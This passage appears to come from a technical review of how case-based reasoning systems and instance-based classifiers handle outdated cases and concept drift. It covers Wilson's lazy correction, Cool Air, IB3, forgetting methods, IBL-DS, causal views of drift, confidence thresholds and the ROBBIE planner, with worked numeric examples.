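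Correcting cases at retrieval has some advantages over rewriting the whole case base. The system corrects only the cases it uses. It can also leave the originals unchanged and apply the correction each time, which preserves the historical record and lets a maintainer withdraw a faulty rule without repairing any cases. Wilson thought this might work better when conditions change quickly, because the system could combine successive rules, as with compound inflation.

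However, the system must know which cases need the correction. If the landlord stores a new flat at the current rent of 1,320, the rule will wrongly raise it by 10 per cent to 1,452. So each case needs a date, or at least a mark showing whether it has already been updated. If a system stores the updated versions, Wilson suggests dropping the rule once enough retrieved cases carry the mark.

### CBMatrix and the new computer

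Wilson applied lazy correction in CBMatrix, a program that advises scientists on solving large systems of linear equations whose coefficients are mostly zero. The data structure used to store a problem affects how fast the calculation runs. CBMatrix retrieves similar past problems, recommends a data structure and predicts its speed.

A new computer, or other programs running at the same time, can make CBMatrix's performance predictions wrong. CBMatrix therefore collects results that are significantly faster or slower than it predicted and looks for a trend, since a single error may come from a busy machine but a steady run of them suggests a lasting change, such as an upgrade. If predictions are consistently 20 per cent too low, CBMatrix installs a rule that raises the prediction from each old case it retrieves.

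Wilson calls this a simple approach to a problem that is generally very complex. One limitation is that raising every prediction by the same percentage leaves their order unchanged. If the new computer runs everything 20 per cent faster, the old recommendations are still right and only the predicted speeds need correcting. But if a different data structure is faster on the new computer, the old recommendation is wrong, and a uniform correction will make the predicted speed more accurate without changing the recommendation.

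### The tuition experiment

Wilson compared correcting old cases with adding new ones, using data from *U.S. News & World Report* on 1,302 American colleges. Each record had 28 features, such as enrolment and students' test scores, and the task was to predict tuition fees. He had data for only one year, so he simulated inflation by raising fees by an average of 2 to 5 per cent a year, with random variation.

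Each run simulated 10 to 20 years, with 5 to 20 queries a year. Wilson chose the queries at random from all the colleges or from a group of similar colleges. He compared four conditions and repeated each experiment ten times with new queries. These are the average errors in a representative trial, with 2 per cent inflation over 15 years and 5 queries a year.

| | Random queries | Queries about similar colleges |
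|---|---|---|
| No learning | 18% | 18% |
| New cases only | 17% | 13% |
| Correction only | 14% | 14% |
| New cases and correction | 14% | 12% |

With random queries, adding new cases helped very little. Over 15 years the system gained at most 75 new cases, scattered among 1,302 colleges, so the nearest match to the next query was usually still an old record. When the queries were about similar colleges, the new cases were concentrated near the likely next query, so the nearest match was more often recent. Correction reduced the error to 14 per cent with both kinds of query, because the rule applied to any old case, even one far from the colleges in recent queries.

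Clustered queries have high problem-distribution regularity, so the experiment connects Leake's second tenet to concept drift. A case base can partly renew itself through ordinary use when similar problems recur often, but otherwise the system has to correct old cases or keep making errors. Wilson expected the queries in most real systems to fall between his two kinds. He also noticed that correcting cases gave very consistent results across runs, while the results from adding cases varied widely.

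Correction could remove only part of the error, since two colleges with similar features can charge different fees. Inflation alone would have made an uncorrected fee about a quarter too low by the fifteenth year, and the remaining 14 per cent error probably came mostly from differences between colleges. Wilson cautions that his experiments gave only a general picture of how each setting affected the results.

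The simulated inflation was easy to correct because it raised all fees at the same average rate, so one line described the error for every college. But if small flats become 10 per cent more expensive and large ones 10 per cent cheaper, the landlord's errors cancel out in the running total, which may never reach the threshold even though every old rent is wrong.

A sudden change causes a different difficulty, because a straight line fitted to the errors represents a single jump as a steady rise. Suppose old rents are right for three years and 25 per cent too low for the next three. A straight line through those six errors forecasts an error of 35 per cent for the seventh year. The landlord would raise an old rent of 1,200 to 1,620 when the right figure is 1,500, which is still closer than leaving it at 1,200.

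### Cool Air after two years of use

*A Case Study of Maintenance of a Commercially Fielded Case-Based Reasoning System* (Watson, 2001) describes the upkeep of Cool Air, a system in daily commercial use. Western Air, an Australian company that installs heating, ventilation and air conditioning, introduced it in May 1998 to help its sales engineers specify and price new installations. Watson was a consultant on the project.

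All of the company's roughly 100 sales engineers had to use Cool Air, which kept a record of every completed installation. It started with about 10,000 cases and added 9,791 in two years. By then the results had become less useful, although searches were no slower. Cool Air first fetched about 20 similar cases from a central database, then ranked them for the engineer. Developers often build the same house many times, so all 20 cases could describe the same installation, but the engineers wanted a choice of designs to work from.

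Watson's remedy was to compare every case with every other and list groups of more than five identical cases. He found 3,587 cases in 77 groups. When he lowered the required similarity to 95 per cent, he found 5,427 cases, or 27 per cent of the case base, in 98 groups. He left smaller groups alone because the engineers found it reassuring to see the same solution several times.

The engineer who then had to choose one case to represent each group admitted that he picked a "likely looking candidate" more or less at random, so Watson wrote a program to pick the case most similar to all the others in its group. The company archived the other 5,329, which left 14,462. The program did not consider age, which matters little if the installations in a group are equally up to date. But if prices or methods have changed, the most typical case may well be an old one.

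Archiving a case in Cool Air changes a status flag in the database so that the search ignores the case. The company had to keep complete records anyway, for accounting and legal reasons. Archiving avoids the worst result of the kind of deletion Smyth and Keane discuss, because the company can restore a case if customers start asking for that kind of installation again. However, the company still has to realise that the archive contains a case it needs.

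Cases also became outdated when manufacturers withdrew equipment, and the company didn't want inexperienced engineers to copy that equipment into new quotations. Each record listed the equipment used, so a database query could find the affected cases and archive them after every significant product change. The system also used a table of related kinds of equipment to widen its searches. Removing obsolete items from that table was harder because it required someone who understood how the database worked, which nobody had planned for.

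Cases that relied on obsolete working practices were even harder to find. The case descriptions did not include how the engineers had done a job. That information was somewhere in the supporting files, or nobody had written it down, so no query could find the affected cases. Watson reports this as an unresolved problem. The system could not detect an outdated method in a retrieved case, but a well-informed engineer might notice it, because the company sent out weekly technical notes and trained its engineers twice a year.

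The company knew when a product had been withdrawn and could look up every case that used it, so Cool Air did not need a trend detector for equipment. The company also knew when working practices had changed, but it could not identify the affected cases. Wilson's method might not have helped with these, because it needs a measurable error after each problem, and an outdated installation method may not produce one.

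### Anticipating which cases will be needed

A maintainer can also act before anything goes wrong. Wilson and Leake give the example of a software company that adds cases to its help desk shortly before launching a new product. The company could not predict questions about the product from its existing cases alone, but it knows the launch date and can work out some of what customers will ask.

If the maintainer has no such knowledge, past demand is the obvious guide. Leake and Wilson (2000) argue in *Remembering Why to Remember* that a small case base with high coverage may still perform poorly, especially when some problems are much more common than others. As an alternative to relative coverage, they propose relative performance, which Wilson's dissertation also describes. For each problem that a case can solve, this metric measures how much adaptation effort the case saves compared with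 the worst other case that could solve the problem. The system can then give more weight to problems that are expected to occur often.

Wilson compared relative performance with relative coverage on a simulated transport network of three cities, where 95 per cent of requests came from one or two of them. In each test, he used each measure to delete cases until the two case bases were the same size. In all but one test, the system needed less effort to adapt the cases kept using relative performance. The advantage was greatest when the 95 per cent came from a single city.

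When requests were spread evenly, the choice between the measures was less clear. Starting from 1,000 cases, Wilson used each measure to order the cases the system considered keeping. Ordering by relative performance left 284 cases, with an average adaptation effort of 2.87, while ordering by relative coverage left 204, with an average of 3.19. The smaller case base therefore needed less storage and searching but slightly more adaptation.

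In the uneven test, Wilson gave the system the actual probability of requests from the busy area. A real system would have to estimate it, and if demand then moved to the third city, the method would already have deleted more of that city's cases because they seemed unlikely to be useful. Weighting by expected demand makes deletion more efficient if the forecast is right, but it increases the harm from a wrong forecast. *Competence Driven Case-Base Mining* similarly estimates a statistical distribution from the raw data and uses it to build a case base meant to preserve competence on future problems, which works only as long as the data still represent those problems.

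More recent work deals with cases that arrive too fast to store. *Case-Base Maintenance: A Streaming Approach* (Zhang, Zhang and Leake, 2016) adapts an algorithm that examines each case once, as it arrives, and either keeps or discards it. The algorithm builds several candidate case bases in parallel, each with a different standard for how much a new case must add. It adds the case to each candidate whose standard it meets, if there is room, and the system uses the best candidate overall.

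Zhang and colleagues tested the method on records of holiday bookings, in streams of up to 1,000 cases, of which it could keep at most 50. Its coverage was at first lower than that of two methods that periodically deleted cases, but eventually exceeded both. One of those two, based on relative coverage, retrieved cases that were closer to the new problems. On the longest stream, Zhang and colleagues' method took about five hours, the relative-coverage method ten, and the other three. They describe the results as preliminary.

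They note that such systems may operate in domains that change, but they did not test this. They drew the bookings in random order from one collection, so the early cases were a fair sample of the later ones. A lasting change in holiday habits would be a harder test, because a candidate case base accepts no more cases once it is full. If it fills up with beach holidays before customers start to prefer skiing, the skiing cases can get in only through another candidate that still has room.

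## Concept drift in classifiers that store examples

The effect of change is easier to measure in classification, where an answer is one of a few labels and is either right or wrong. A classifier that stores examples is a case base in which each case is just a description and a label, such as an email and the word "spam". It gives a new problem the label of the most similar example or examples. It does not adapt that label, so its accuracy depends mainly on which examples it keeps and how it compares them.

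### Testing each example's record

In 1991, Aha, Kibler and Albert described three classifiers that store examples. IB1 stores every example it sees. IB2 saves space by storing only the examples it misclassifies, since most of these lie near the boundary between two classes. But it also tends to misclassify examples whose descriptions contain errors, so it stores those too. In an artificial test with random errors in 10 per cent of the feature values, faulty examples made up 28.3 per cent of those it stored.

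IB3 stores the same kind of example but doesn't use an example until that example has a good record. Whenever a labelled example arrives, IB3 checks whether the stored examples close to it have the same label, and updates their scores. It then compares each stored example's accuracy with the share of all examples that have its label. This is necessary because if 90 per cent of emails are legitimate, any stored email labelled legitimate will be right about 90 per cent of the time by chance.

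IB3 puts one confidence interval around a stored example's accuracy and another around its label's share of the training examples. It accepts the example if the accuracy interval is entirely above the other, drops it if the accuracy interval is entirely below, and waits if the two overlap. It requires 90 per cent confidence to accept an example but only 75 per cent to drop one, so a moderately poor record is enough for removal. In a task described by Aha and colleagues, reading digits on a faulty display, one stored example was right in 46 per cent of 53 attempts, while its digit made up 12 per cent of the 250 training examples. At 90 per cent confidence, the interval for accuracy runs from about 35 to 57 per cent and the interval for the digit's share from about 9 to 16 per cent, so IB3 accepts the example. It had first passed the test after about 120 training examples.

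IB3's advantage was greatest on noisy data. On Hungarian heart disease records, IB1 was 58.7 per cent accurate and IB2 55.9 per cent, while IB3 reached 80.5 per cent using only 7.5 per cent of the examples. On the voting records of members of Congress, which contain little noise, IB3 did about as well as IB1.

Aha and colleagues designed IB3's test to handle noise, and their theory assumes that examples come from a fixed distribution. They acknowledge that IB3 cannot distinguish noise from a valid class that has only a few examples. A new kind of problem also has only a few examples at first, so IB3 may treat it as noise.

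IB3 can eventually drop outdated examples as well, but Beringer and Hüllermeier's *Efficient Instance-Based Learning on Data Streams* describes its adaptation as relatively slow. This is partly because IB3 judges each example by its accuracy over its whole record. Suppose a stored example has been right 90 times out of 100, and then the environment changes so that it is right only one time in ten. If half of all examples have its label, IB3 cannot drop it before its overall accuracy falls to 50 per cent, which takes another 100 attempts. The better an example's record was before the change, the longer IB3 keeps it afterwards.

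### Forgetting by age, by place and by error

A classifier can adapt faster by keeping only recent examples. A fixed window might hold the last 200 and delete the oldest whenever a new one arrives. This removes every outdated example within a known time, but it also removes old examples that are still correct. If the landlord kept only his last ten records and spent a year letting only small flats, he would lose his records of large ones, even if their rents had not changed.

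Salganicoff (1993), in *Explicit Forgetting Algorithms for Memory Based Learning*, compared three ways of forgetting. Time-weighted forgetting slightly reduces every stored example's weight each time a new example arrives, and deletes any example whose weight falls below a threshold. Its effect is much like a window's.

Locally weighted forgetting reduces an old example's weight only when new examples arrive near it. Beringer and Hüllermeier give the rule. When a new example arrives, the method finds its k nearest neighbours in memory and multiplies the weight of the i-th by

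τ + (1 − τ) dᵢ² / dₖ²

where dᵢ is that neighbour's distance from the new example, dₖ is the distance of the furthest of the k neighbours, and τ is a setting between 0 and 1. If τ is 0.5, an old example with exactly the same description as the new one loses half its weight, while the furthest neighbour loses nothing. The landlord's records of large flats would survive a year of small ones, because few of the new flats would be close to them in size.

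Local forgetting replaces old examples with newer ones from the same area, whether or not their labels agree. This reduces accuracy in a stable world, where more examples would normally mean fewer errors. Salganicoff's remaining method therefore records, for each example, whether its label was right the last n times the example was among the nearest neighbours of a new problem. If this recent accuracy is too low, the method deactivates the example but keeps it in memory, and can reactivate it if its accuracy improves.

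If only the 20 most recent attempts count (n = 20), the recorded accuracy of the example that was right 90 times out of 100 falls to 50 per cent after 10 further attempts rather than after 100.

Salganicoff tested the methods on a task in which the correct classification switched repeatedly between two rules. Without forgetting, the classifier could not follow the changes. The error-based method followed them about as well as local forgetting and came closer to the lowest achievable error rate once the rule stopped changing.

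*Tolerating Concept and Sampling Shift in Lazy Learning* (Salganicoff, 1997) develops this idea into Prediction Error Context Switching (PECS). Salganicoff reports that PECS had the best overall accuracy across tasks in which the rule, the distribution of problems or both changed over time. In static tasks, it was competitive with classifiers that keep every example in use. Because PECS never deletes examples, its memory use keeps growing, and Beringer and Hüllermeier rule it out for data streams, where examples can arrive without end.

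### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

The best way to forget stored examples also depends on how the change unfolds. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010) illustrates the main patterns with a newspaper reader called Kate. Her interest changes suddenly when she has to write an article about meat prices in New Zealand. It changes gradually when she thinks about buying a flat and chooses property news more and more often. Her interest in the biographies of racing drivers recurs with the racing calendar but not on a fixed schedule, because she may watch a race live and look up the drivers midweek. Žliobaitė distinguishes gradual change, in which old and new patterns occur side by side for a while, from incremental change, which consists of many small steps.

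According to Žliobaitė, designers generally prefer windows for sudden change, because all examples from before the change are outdated. For gradual and recurring change, they prefer methods that can select examples from any period. Early in a gradual change, an example of the new pattern is easy to mistake for noise, which is a particular problem for a cautious test like IB3's.

Beringer and Hüllermeier measured how several methods, including their own IBL-DS, handled different patterns. They used artificial streams of 20,000 examples, added 5 per cent random noise to the labels, and repeated each test 200 times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the stream, on test problems spread evenly over the range of possible descriptions.

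| Stream | What changes | Last 200 examples | Last 800 examples | Local forgetting | IBL-DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine2 | The two labels swap every 2,000 examples | 86.9 | 77.2 | 86.8 | 92.6 |
| Means5 | The centres of five classes move steadily | 70.3 | 76.4 | 83.0 | 79.4 |
| Stagger | A new rule applies every 2,000 examples | 91.0 | 86.4 | 50.9 | 97.1 |
| Distrib | Only the region that examples come from | 50.6 | 52.1 | 89.4 | 90.6 |

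A short window did better when the labels swapped suddenly, and a long one did better when the classes moved steadily, so no fixed length suited both. Local forgetting worked well with steady movement but failed on Stagger, probably because Stagger's examples have only 12 possible descriptions. Many stored examples are therefore the same distance from a new one, and distance is little help in choosing which to forget.

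Distrib is a pure case of covariate shift. Its problems are points in a square divided into quarters, and diagonally opposite quarters have the same label. The labels never change, but each run of 2,000 examples comes from a single quarter. A window of 200 examples therefore usually covers only one quarter, and nearly all of its examples have the same label. The classifier gives that label to the whole square and is right about half the time.

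Someone monitoring the classifier might not notice that it has lost the other three quarters, because the problems arriving come from the current one. On those problems, the 200-example window was right 90.2 per cent of the time, and local forgetting did only slightly better, at 94.3 per cent. The loss reduces accuracy when problems from the other quarters return, or when a user asks about one in the meantime.

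For a classifier that stores examples, it matters a great deal whether the correct labels change or only the distribution of problems. Old examples become wrong on Sine2 and should be removed, but on Distrib they all remain as good as they were. These results count against Žliobaitė's view that the distinction makes no essential practical difference. She treats both changes as drift, reasoning that the probability of a label depends on how the examples in each class are distributed. A window depends heavily on the assumption that the next problem will come from the same source as the latest ones. Žliobaitė observes that most methods rely on this assumption, though it is usually left unstated.

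Sine2 also has recurring change, because every second swap restores an earlier rule. A method that has deleted the old examples must learn that rule again, whereas PECS could reactivate them. Beringer and Hüllermeier did not include PECS in their comparison, so their results do not measure how much reactivation would have helped.

### Detecting a change before forgetting

IBL-DS combines local deletion with a test for sudden change. When a new example arrives, the method finds the 30 nearest stored examples. If the new example's label is the most common one among the five most recent of these, the method deletes older close neighbours with a different label. It keeps the most recent examples because it is too early to tell whether they are noise or the start of a change.

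The test for sudden change uses the share of errors in the last 100 predictions, p, and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/100). IBL-DS remembers the lowest error rate so far, p_min, with its standard deviation s_min, and reports a change if

p + s > p_min + 3.09 s_min

where 3.09 corresponds to a confidence level of 99.9 per cent. Suppose the classifier's best result was 10 errors in 100, so s_min is 0.03 and the right side is about 0.193. Fifteen errors give 0.186 on the left, which is not enough, but 16 give 0.197 and trigger the test. IBL-DS then uses the last 20 predictions to estimate how serious the change is. If half of those were wrong, the error rate has risen by 40 percentage points, and IBL-DS deletes 40 per cent of its examples. It deletes mostly old ones and spreads the deletions evenly over the range of descriptions.

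Deleting examples evenly across all areas makes sense if the whole rule has changed, but if only one area has changed, it also removes good examples from the others. The test can also respond to covariate shift, because errors rise when problems start to arrive from an area with few examples. Deleting old examples will not help in that case. IBL-DS still did well on Distrib, so any such false alarms evidently did little harm in that stream.

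A drift test based on prediction errors requires the correct labels. Beringer and Hüllermeier supplied the label after every prediction, which they acknowledge is probably unrealistic. In practice, labels may arrive late or only for some problems, and the test would then take longer to collect 100 results.

Ning Lu, Guangquan Zhang and Jie Lu proposed in 2014 to compare the cases themselves. Their method measures the difference between an older and a newer sample of cases using a competence model, which, like the coverage models used for deletion, records which cases can solve which problems. A permutation test then estimates the probability that chance would produce a difference at least that large. It pools the two samples, repeatedly splits the pool at random, and measures the difference each time. With five old and five new cases, there are 252 possible splits. If only the real split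 and the same split with old and new swapped give a difference that large, the probability is 2 in 252, or about 0.8 per cent.

This kind of detector can also locate the part of the case base where competence has changed, which an overall error rate cannot do. In 2016, the group and Ramon Lopez de Mantaras published a related case-editing method that uses drift detection to help decide which cases to remove. Both approaches need newer cases with known solutions.

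### A spam filter that also changes its features

Spam is a difficult test because spammers deliberately change their messages to get past filters that have learned to recognise the old ones. *A Case-Based Technique for Tracking Concept Drift in Spam Filtering* (Delany, Cunningham and colleagues, 2004) describes a filter that regularly adds misclassified emails to its case base and periodically selects a new set of features for describing all the emails.

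Adding new cases may not be enough to handle concept drift, because a spam filter that stores examples compares emails only on the features it has selected. Suppose it selected words from last year's mail, and this year's spam advertises a product that nobody had heard of then. The product's name is the best clue, but it is not among the features, so it has no effect on the similarity score. The new spam may look exactly like ordinary mail to the filter, and adding more of it would produce identical descriptions, some labeled spam and others labeled ordinary mail. Selecting the features again lets the filter use the name when it compares old and new emails.

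Delany and colleagues report that both levels of updating tracked the drift effectively. Their filter later went into use as ECUE, and Delany, Cunningham and Smith (2006) evaluated it over an extended period. It can adapt to one person's preferences and to changes in both legitimate mail and spam. A considerable part of the engineering work went into making it operate with existing email systems, so that users could easily manage the training data.

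Adding only misclassified emails follows the same rule as IB2, so it probably has a similar weakness. If a user mistakenly marks a newsletter as spam, the filter will count its correct classification as an error and store the newsletter with the wrong label. The method also relies on users to notice mistakes. They will see spam in the inbox but may never check the spam folder for legitimate messages.

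### What nearest-neighbour guarantees require

Aha and colleagues prove that IB1 will, with high probability, learn a good approximation of a class if it sees enough random examples from a fixed distribution. They first show that nearly every new problem will have a stored example within a small distance ε. The classifier can then go wrong only near the boundary between classes or in the small part of the range that the examples do not cover. It needs more examples when the boundary is longer.

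For problems with two features, each scaled from 0 to 1, the number of examples that guarantees this coverage is

N > (m/γ) ln(m/δ), where m = ⌈√2/ε⌉²

Here γ is the share of problems that may lack a close example, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. If ε is 0.1 and both γ and δ are 0.05, N is about 38,000. With three features, the corresponding formula gives about 1.4 million. These are worst-case figures, and a real classifier may need far fewer examples, but they show how quickly stored examples become sparse as features are added.

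When the answer is a number, the steepness of the relation plays the same part as the length of the boundary. Albert and Aha (1991), in *Analyses of Instance-Based Learning Algorithms*, bound the difficulty of prediction by the largest slope between examples. A short calculation extends this to change over time. Suppose the right answer now changes by at most M for each unit of distance. If a system copies the answer from a stored case at distance d, then

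error ≤ M × d + (change in the case's own right answer since it was stored)

Under covariate shift, all of the error comes from the distance to the nearest record. For the landlord's 150-square-metre flat, M is 20 and the nearest record is 70 square metres away, so the error can be up to 20 × 70 = 1,400, which is exactly the error he makes by copying that record. Only adding records of large flats will reduce the error, no matter how many small flats he has on file.

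Under concept drift, an old case can mislead even when it matches the new one exactly, as the landlord's did after rents rose. More records from before the rise would not help, even if they all matched exactly.

The guarantee for IB1 assumes a fixed distribution and a fixed rule, so it does not apply when either changes. Deleting stored examples can increase the distance between a new case and its nearest stored example, so it is worth doing only if it removes more error from outdated answers than it adds.

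### Similar changes with different causes

In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) classify drift by which part of the data-generating process has changed. They argue that different causes can produce similar changes in the observed data but require different adaptations.

In one of their examples, patients with severe disease are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If severe disease becomes more common, the observed relation between treatment and recovery may change, even though the treatment works as well as before. In another example, patients develop resistance to a drug, so the drug's effect itself changes.

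A change in the mix of patients can affect the overall recovery rate in the same way as a change in how well the treatment works. Suppose 90 per cent of treated patients with mild disease recover, and 50 per cent of those with severe disease. If half the treated patients are severe cases, the overall recovery rate is 70 per cent. If the share of severe cases rises to 80 per cent, the overall rate falls to 58 per cent. It would also fall to 58 per cent if the mix stayed the same and resistance reduced recovery by 12 percentage points in both groups.

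A hospital whose records omit severity sees the same fall in performance whether its mix of patients has changed or its patients have become resistant to treatment. If the mix has changed, the old cases are still correct, and deleting them would throw away good evidence. The remedy is to add severity to the descriptions so that retrieval can match patients properly. If patients have become resistant, the old cases are out of date, and adding severity will not correct them.

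Barboza and colleagues also describe structural drift, in which an additional factor begins to influence the outcome. In their example, demand for a product depends only on its price until a new policy makes a tax matter too. The system then needs a new feature and recent cases that record how that feature affects the outcome. The spam filter likewise needs a new feature when spammers start to advertise a new product.

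Sometimes a system can correct its predictions without changing its stored cases. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (Lemberger and Panico, 2020) describes prior shift, in which the proportions of the classes change but the examples within each class look the same. Suppose half the stored emails are spam, but spam now makes up 80 per cent of incoming mail. The correction multiplies the estimated probability of spam by 0.8/0.5 and that of legitimate mail by 0.2/0.5, then rescales them to add up to 1. If 40 per cent of the stored emails similar to a new message are spam, the corrected probability is about 73 per cent, so the filter should treat the message as spam.

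The probability of a label for the same description has changed, so this is concept drift even in the narrow sense, although every stored email still has the right label. Lemberger and Panico show how to estimate the new proportions of spam and legitimate mail from unlabelled messages. They start with a guess, use it to calculate the probability that each message is spam, take the average as the next guess, and repeat until the figure settles. This works only if spam and legitimate mail each look the way they did before. If spammers have also changed their wording, the estimate may be wrong.

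The cause is hardest to identify when the system never recorded the relevant factor. According to Barboza and colleagues, if a hidden factor influences both the treatment and the outcome, observational data alone cannot show that the treatment's own effect has stayed the same. To tell whether its old cases were out of date, the hospital would have to start recording severity or run a randomized trial of the treatment.

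## Noticing that no past case fits

A hospital can investigate why its results have got worse, but a system given a new problem has to decide at once whether to use the nearest case. The search always returns a case, so the system needs other evidence that the case fits. It can check how much the nearest case differs from the problem, whether several near cases agree, and whether events turn out as the case led it to expect. Wilson thought a system should ideally detect for itself when its knowledge needs updating, but each of these checks can miss a change that another would catch.

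### Distance and disagreement

The search already computes the distance to the nearest case, so the system can check it before answering. For the 150-square-metre flat, the distance is 70 square metres, which is plainly too far to copy the old case's answer. But after rents rise, an old record can match a new inquiry exactly and still be wrong. Distance measures only how well two descriptions match, so it can't be used to detect that a case is old or that the descriptions leave out the view from the flat.

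Disagreement among the nearest cases can reveal both. If the landlord has one 60-square-metre flat on file at 1,200 and another at 1,500, he knows that something separates them, though he still has to find out whether it is the date or the view. But this check fails when all the cases share the same error. Before he recorded the second flat, all his records dated from before the rise and agreed perfectly.

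Agreement among past cases can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Cool Air's 20 retrieved cases could all describe the same installation, and their agreement would then be no stronger evidence than a single record. The landlord's three old rents always agree when he scales them by floor area, even when the estimate is wrong.

When a system reuses a case, it can combine several such signs into a single confidence value. These can include the number of retrieved cases that share the best solution and the average similarity of the cases that suggest a different one. A program that learns decision trees can select the signs that best separated right answers from wrong ones in the past. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a calculation and keeps the better versions, can then tune how the system combines these signs and retune it later.

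Past accuracy is a more direct guide than agreement. Olsson, Gillblad and colleagues, in *Explaining Probabilistic Fault Diagnosis and Classification using Case-based Reasoning*, propose justifying a classifier's answer by its accuracy on the most similar past cases. If it was right about nine of the ten most similar faults, a user has some reason to trust it on this one. Premraj likewise meant his reliability records partly to show users how far to trust a prediction. These measures can identify areas where the cases have always been poor guides, but after a change they will be too high until enough new results have come in.

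### Where to set the limit

A system that uses any of these signs to decline a question needs a threshold. Suppose the landlord looks back over 100 inquiries and counts how often copying the nearest rent led to a serious error. In this invented example, a serious error costs him 400 on average, and a valuer charges 100 to answer an inquiry for him.

| Furthest case he will use | Inquiries answered | Serious errors | Sent to the valuer | Total cost |
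|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m² | 50 | 2 | 50 | 5,800 |
| 10 m² | 75 | 5 | 25 | 4,500 |
| 20 m² | 90 | 10 | 10 | 5,000 |
| No limit | 100 | 17 | 0 | 6,800 |

The cheapest limit is 10 square metres. Raising it to 20 would let him answer 15 more inquiries and save 1,500 in fees, but five of those answers would be seriously wrong and cost 2,000. He should answer when the chance of a serious error is below 25 per cent, which is the valuer's fee of 100 divided by the 400 that an error costs. If the valuer charged 150, that figure would rise to 37.5 per cent and the best limit would be 20 square metres. The best limit therefore depends on the costs of an error and an unanswered question, as well as on how similar the cases are.

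It also depends on the market staying as it was during those 100 inquiries. If rents rise by a quarter, the distances do not change, so the landlord goes on answering the same 75 inquiries, and most of his answers are now too low.

### A set of possible answers

A system can return every answer that its cases do not rule out, rather than one answer or none. Hüllermeier's *Credible Case-Based Inference Using Similarity Profiles* presents a way to do this that formally models the assumption that similar problems have similar solutions. A similarity profile describes how similar two solutions must be, given how similar their problems are. The system has to estimate the profile from its cases.

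A version with distances shows how the method works. The landlord sorts pairs of flats into bands by their difference in size, and for each band he notes h, the largest difference in rent between two flats on file. Among his original three flats, h is 400 for gaps of up to 20 square metres and 800 for gaps between 20 and 40. For a new flat of size x, the set of possible rents is

{y : |y − yᵢ| ≤ h(|x − xᵢ|) for every stored flat i}

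where xᵢ and yᵢ are the size and rent of flat i. For 55 square metres, the 40-square-metre flat allows rents from 400 to 1,200, the 60-square-metre flat allows 800 to 1,600, and the 80-square-metre flat allows 800 to 2,400. Only rents from 800 to 1,200 satisfy all three. At 20 per square metre the right rent is 1,100, which is in the set.

A size of 150 square metres differs from the sizes on file by 70, 90 and 110. No two sizes on file differ by that much, so the records don't rule out any rent. The landlord can tell from this that no past case helps, without having to choose a distance limit.

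A counting argument shows where a guarantee can come from. Suppose the n stored flats and the new one are independent draws from the same market. Any of the n + 1 flats is then equally likely to be the new one. In each band, some pair has the largest difference in rent, and the new flat can exceed the recorded limit only if it belongs to that pair. The chance of this is at most 2/(n + 1). With m bands, therefore,

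chance that the right rent is outside the set ≤ 2m/(n + 1)

With two bands and three flats the bound is 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing. With 79 flats it is 5 per cent. The bound applies to the average over the flats that might come up, so the set could be wrong much more often for some kinds of flat than for others.

The argument fails if the new flat comes from a different market. If rents have risen by a quarter, the right rent for 60 square metres is 1,500. The old 40-square-metre flat allows rents up to 1,200 and the old 80-square-metre flat allows rents from 1,200, so the set contains only 1,200, which is the method's most precise answer but is wrong. Hüllermeier states in *Toward a Probabilistic Formalization of Case-Based Inference* that a formal version of the similarity hypothesis amounts to assuming a particular stochastic model, with the stored cases as its data. The reliability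 figure depends on that model, and the calculation does not check whether the model still holds.

### ROBBIE and the missed case

A flawed search may also cause a poor match. Fox (1995), in *Introspective Learning for Case-Based Planning*, gives the example of a woman who drives to a job interview in a new city and finds a street on her route is one-way in the wrong direction. She knew one-way streets existed but had not considered them when she planned the route. Learning to check the direction of every street would help her more than learning about this one street.

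Fox's program ROBBIE plans walking routes through a simulated town. It begins with limited knowledge of the map and a few sample routes, and stores new routes as cases. A separate component monitors the planner by comparing each step of its reasoning with a model of how an ideal case-based planner would behave. The model is a set of assertions, including that retrieval will find at least one relevant case and that no case in memory is more similar to the problem than the one retrieved.

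When an assertion fails, the component follows causal links to earlier assertions that may have failed unnoticed. For instance, if retrieval finds nothing, the planner may not be using the best retrieval criteria, and the repair is to add a missing feature. In *Introspective Reasoning in a Case-Based Planner*, Fox and Leake (1994) considered an earlier list of high-level assertions too general to specify causes or repairs easily, so they proposed a hierarchy of assertions, from general to specific.

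Sometimes a system can tell that a past case was a poor match only after adapting it. *Experience, Introspection, and Expertise* describes a city with a river and a single bridge. The planner wants a route to a point across the river and retrieves the old route whose endpoints are closest on the map. That route stops near the destination but on the wrong bank, so the planner has to go most of the way back and cross the bridge. It still reaches a correct solution, but only after much unnecessary adaptation, so a system that learned only from failed plans would learn nothing from this case.

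The remedy is to search memory again with the finished route. If another stored route resembles the finished one more closely than the retrieved route did, the planner picked the wrong case. It then looks for a feature that would have led it to the better case and uses that feature in later searches. Here, the feature is that the start and the destination are on opposite banks.

Initial tests used 20 to 25 cases, randomly chosen journeys and a planner that could adapt routes only in very limited ways. Learning new features reduced the average number of cases the planner considered by 33 per cent. It also enabled the planner to adapt all the routes it retrieved, up from 75 per cent. Fox later compared ROBBIE with and without feature learning on several sequences of problems. Average success rates were higher with feature learning, and when the problems came in random order, they also declined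 more slowly. In one anomalous sequence, though, typical success rates were similar with and without feature learning, and the best runs came from learning cases alone.

ROBBIE's second search can show that a better case was on file. It is less informative if there was no better case, because the best of several unsuitable routes would still pass. *Experience, Introspection, and Expertise* describes a related problem for a system that searches its memory for the information it needs to adapt a case. When a search fails, either the information is missing or the search plan was poor. The paper proposes trying other search plans, up to a fixed limit. If one succeeds, the earlier plans were poor. If none does, the system can't determine which explanation is right, but it can record the failed plans and learn from them if the information later turns up in memory.

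A change in the town raises a similar question of blame. Fox distinguishes a failure of reasoning from an event that the planner could not have predicted, such as a traffic accident closing a street. New retrieval features will not help with the accident. If the street stays closed, the first failure is still bad luck, but a planner that has recorded the closure and tries the street again has made a mistake. ROBBIE can detect and explain failures throughout the planning process, but it can repair only poor retrieval.

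ROBBIE also shows that a mismatch with expectations can appear before the result does. Fox describes a student who spends ten minutes on a quiz problem marked as taking five, realises that something must be wrong, and finds a shortcut. A planner that records how much adaptation its cases usually need could treat an unusually long adaptation as a sign that the case doesn't fit, before anyone acts on the plan.

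### Expectations during play

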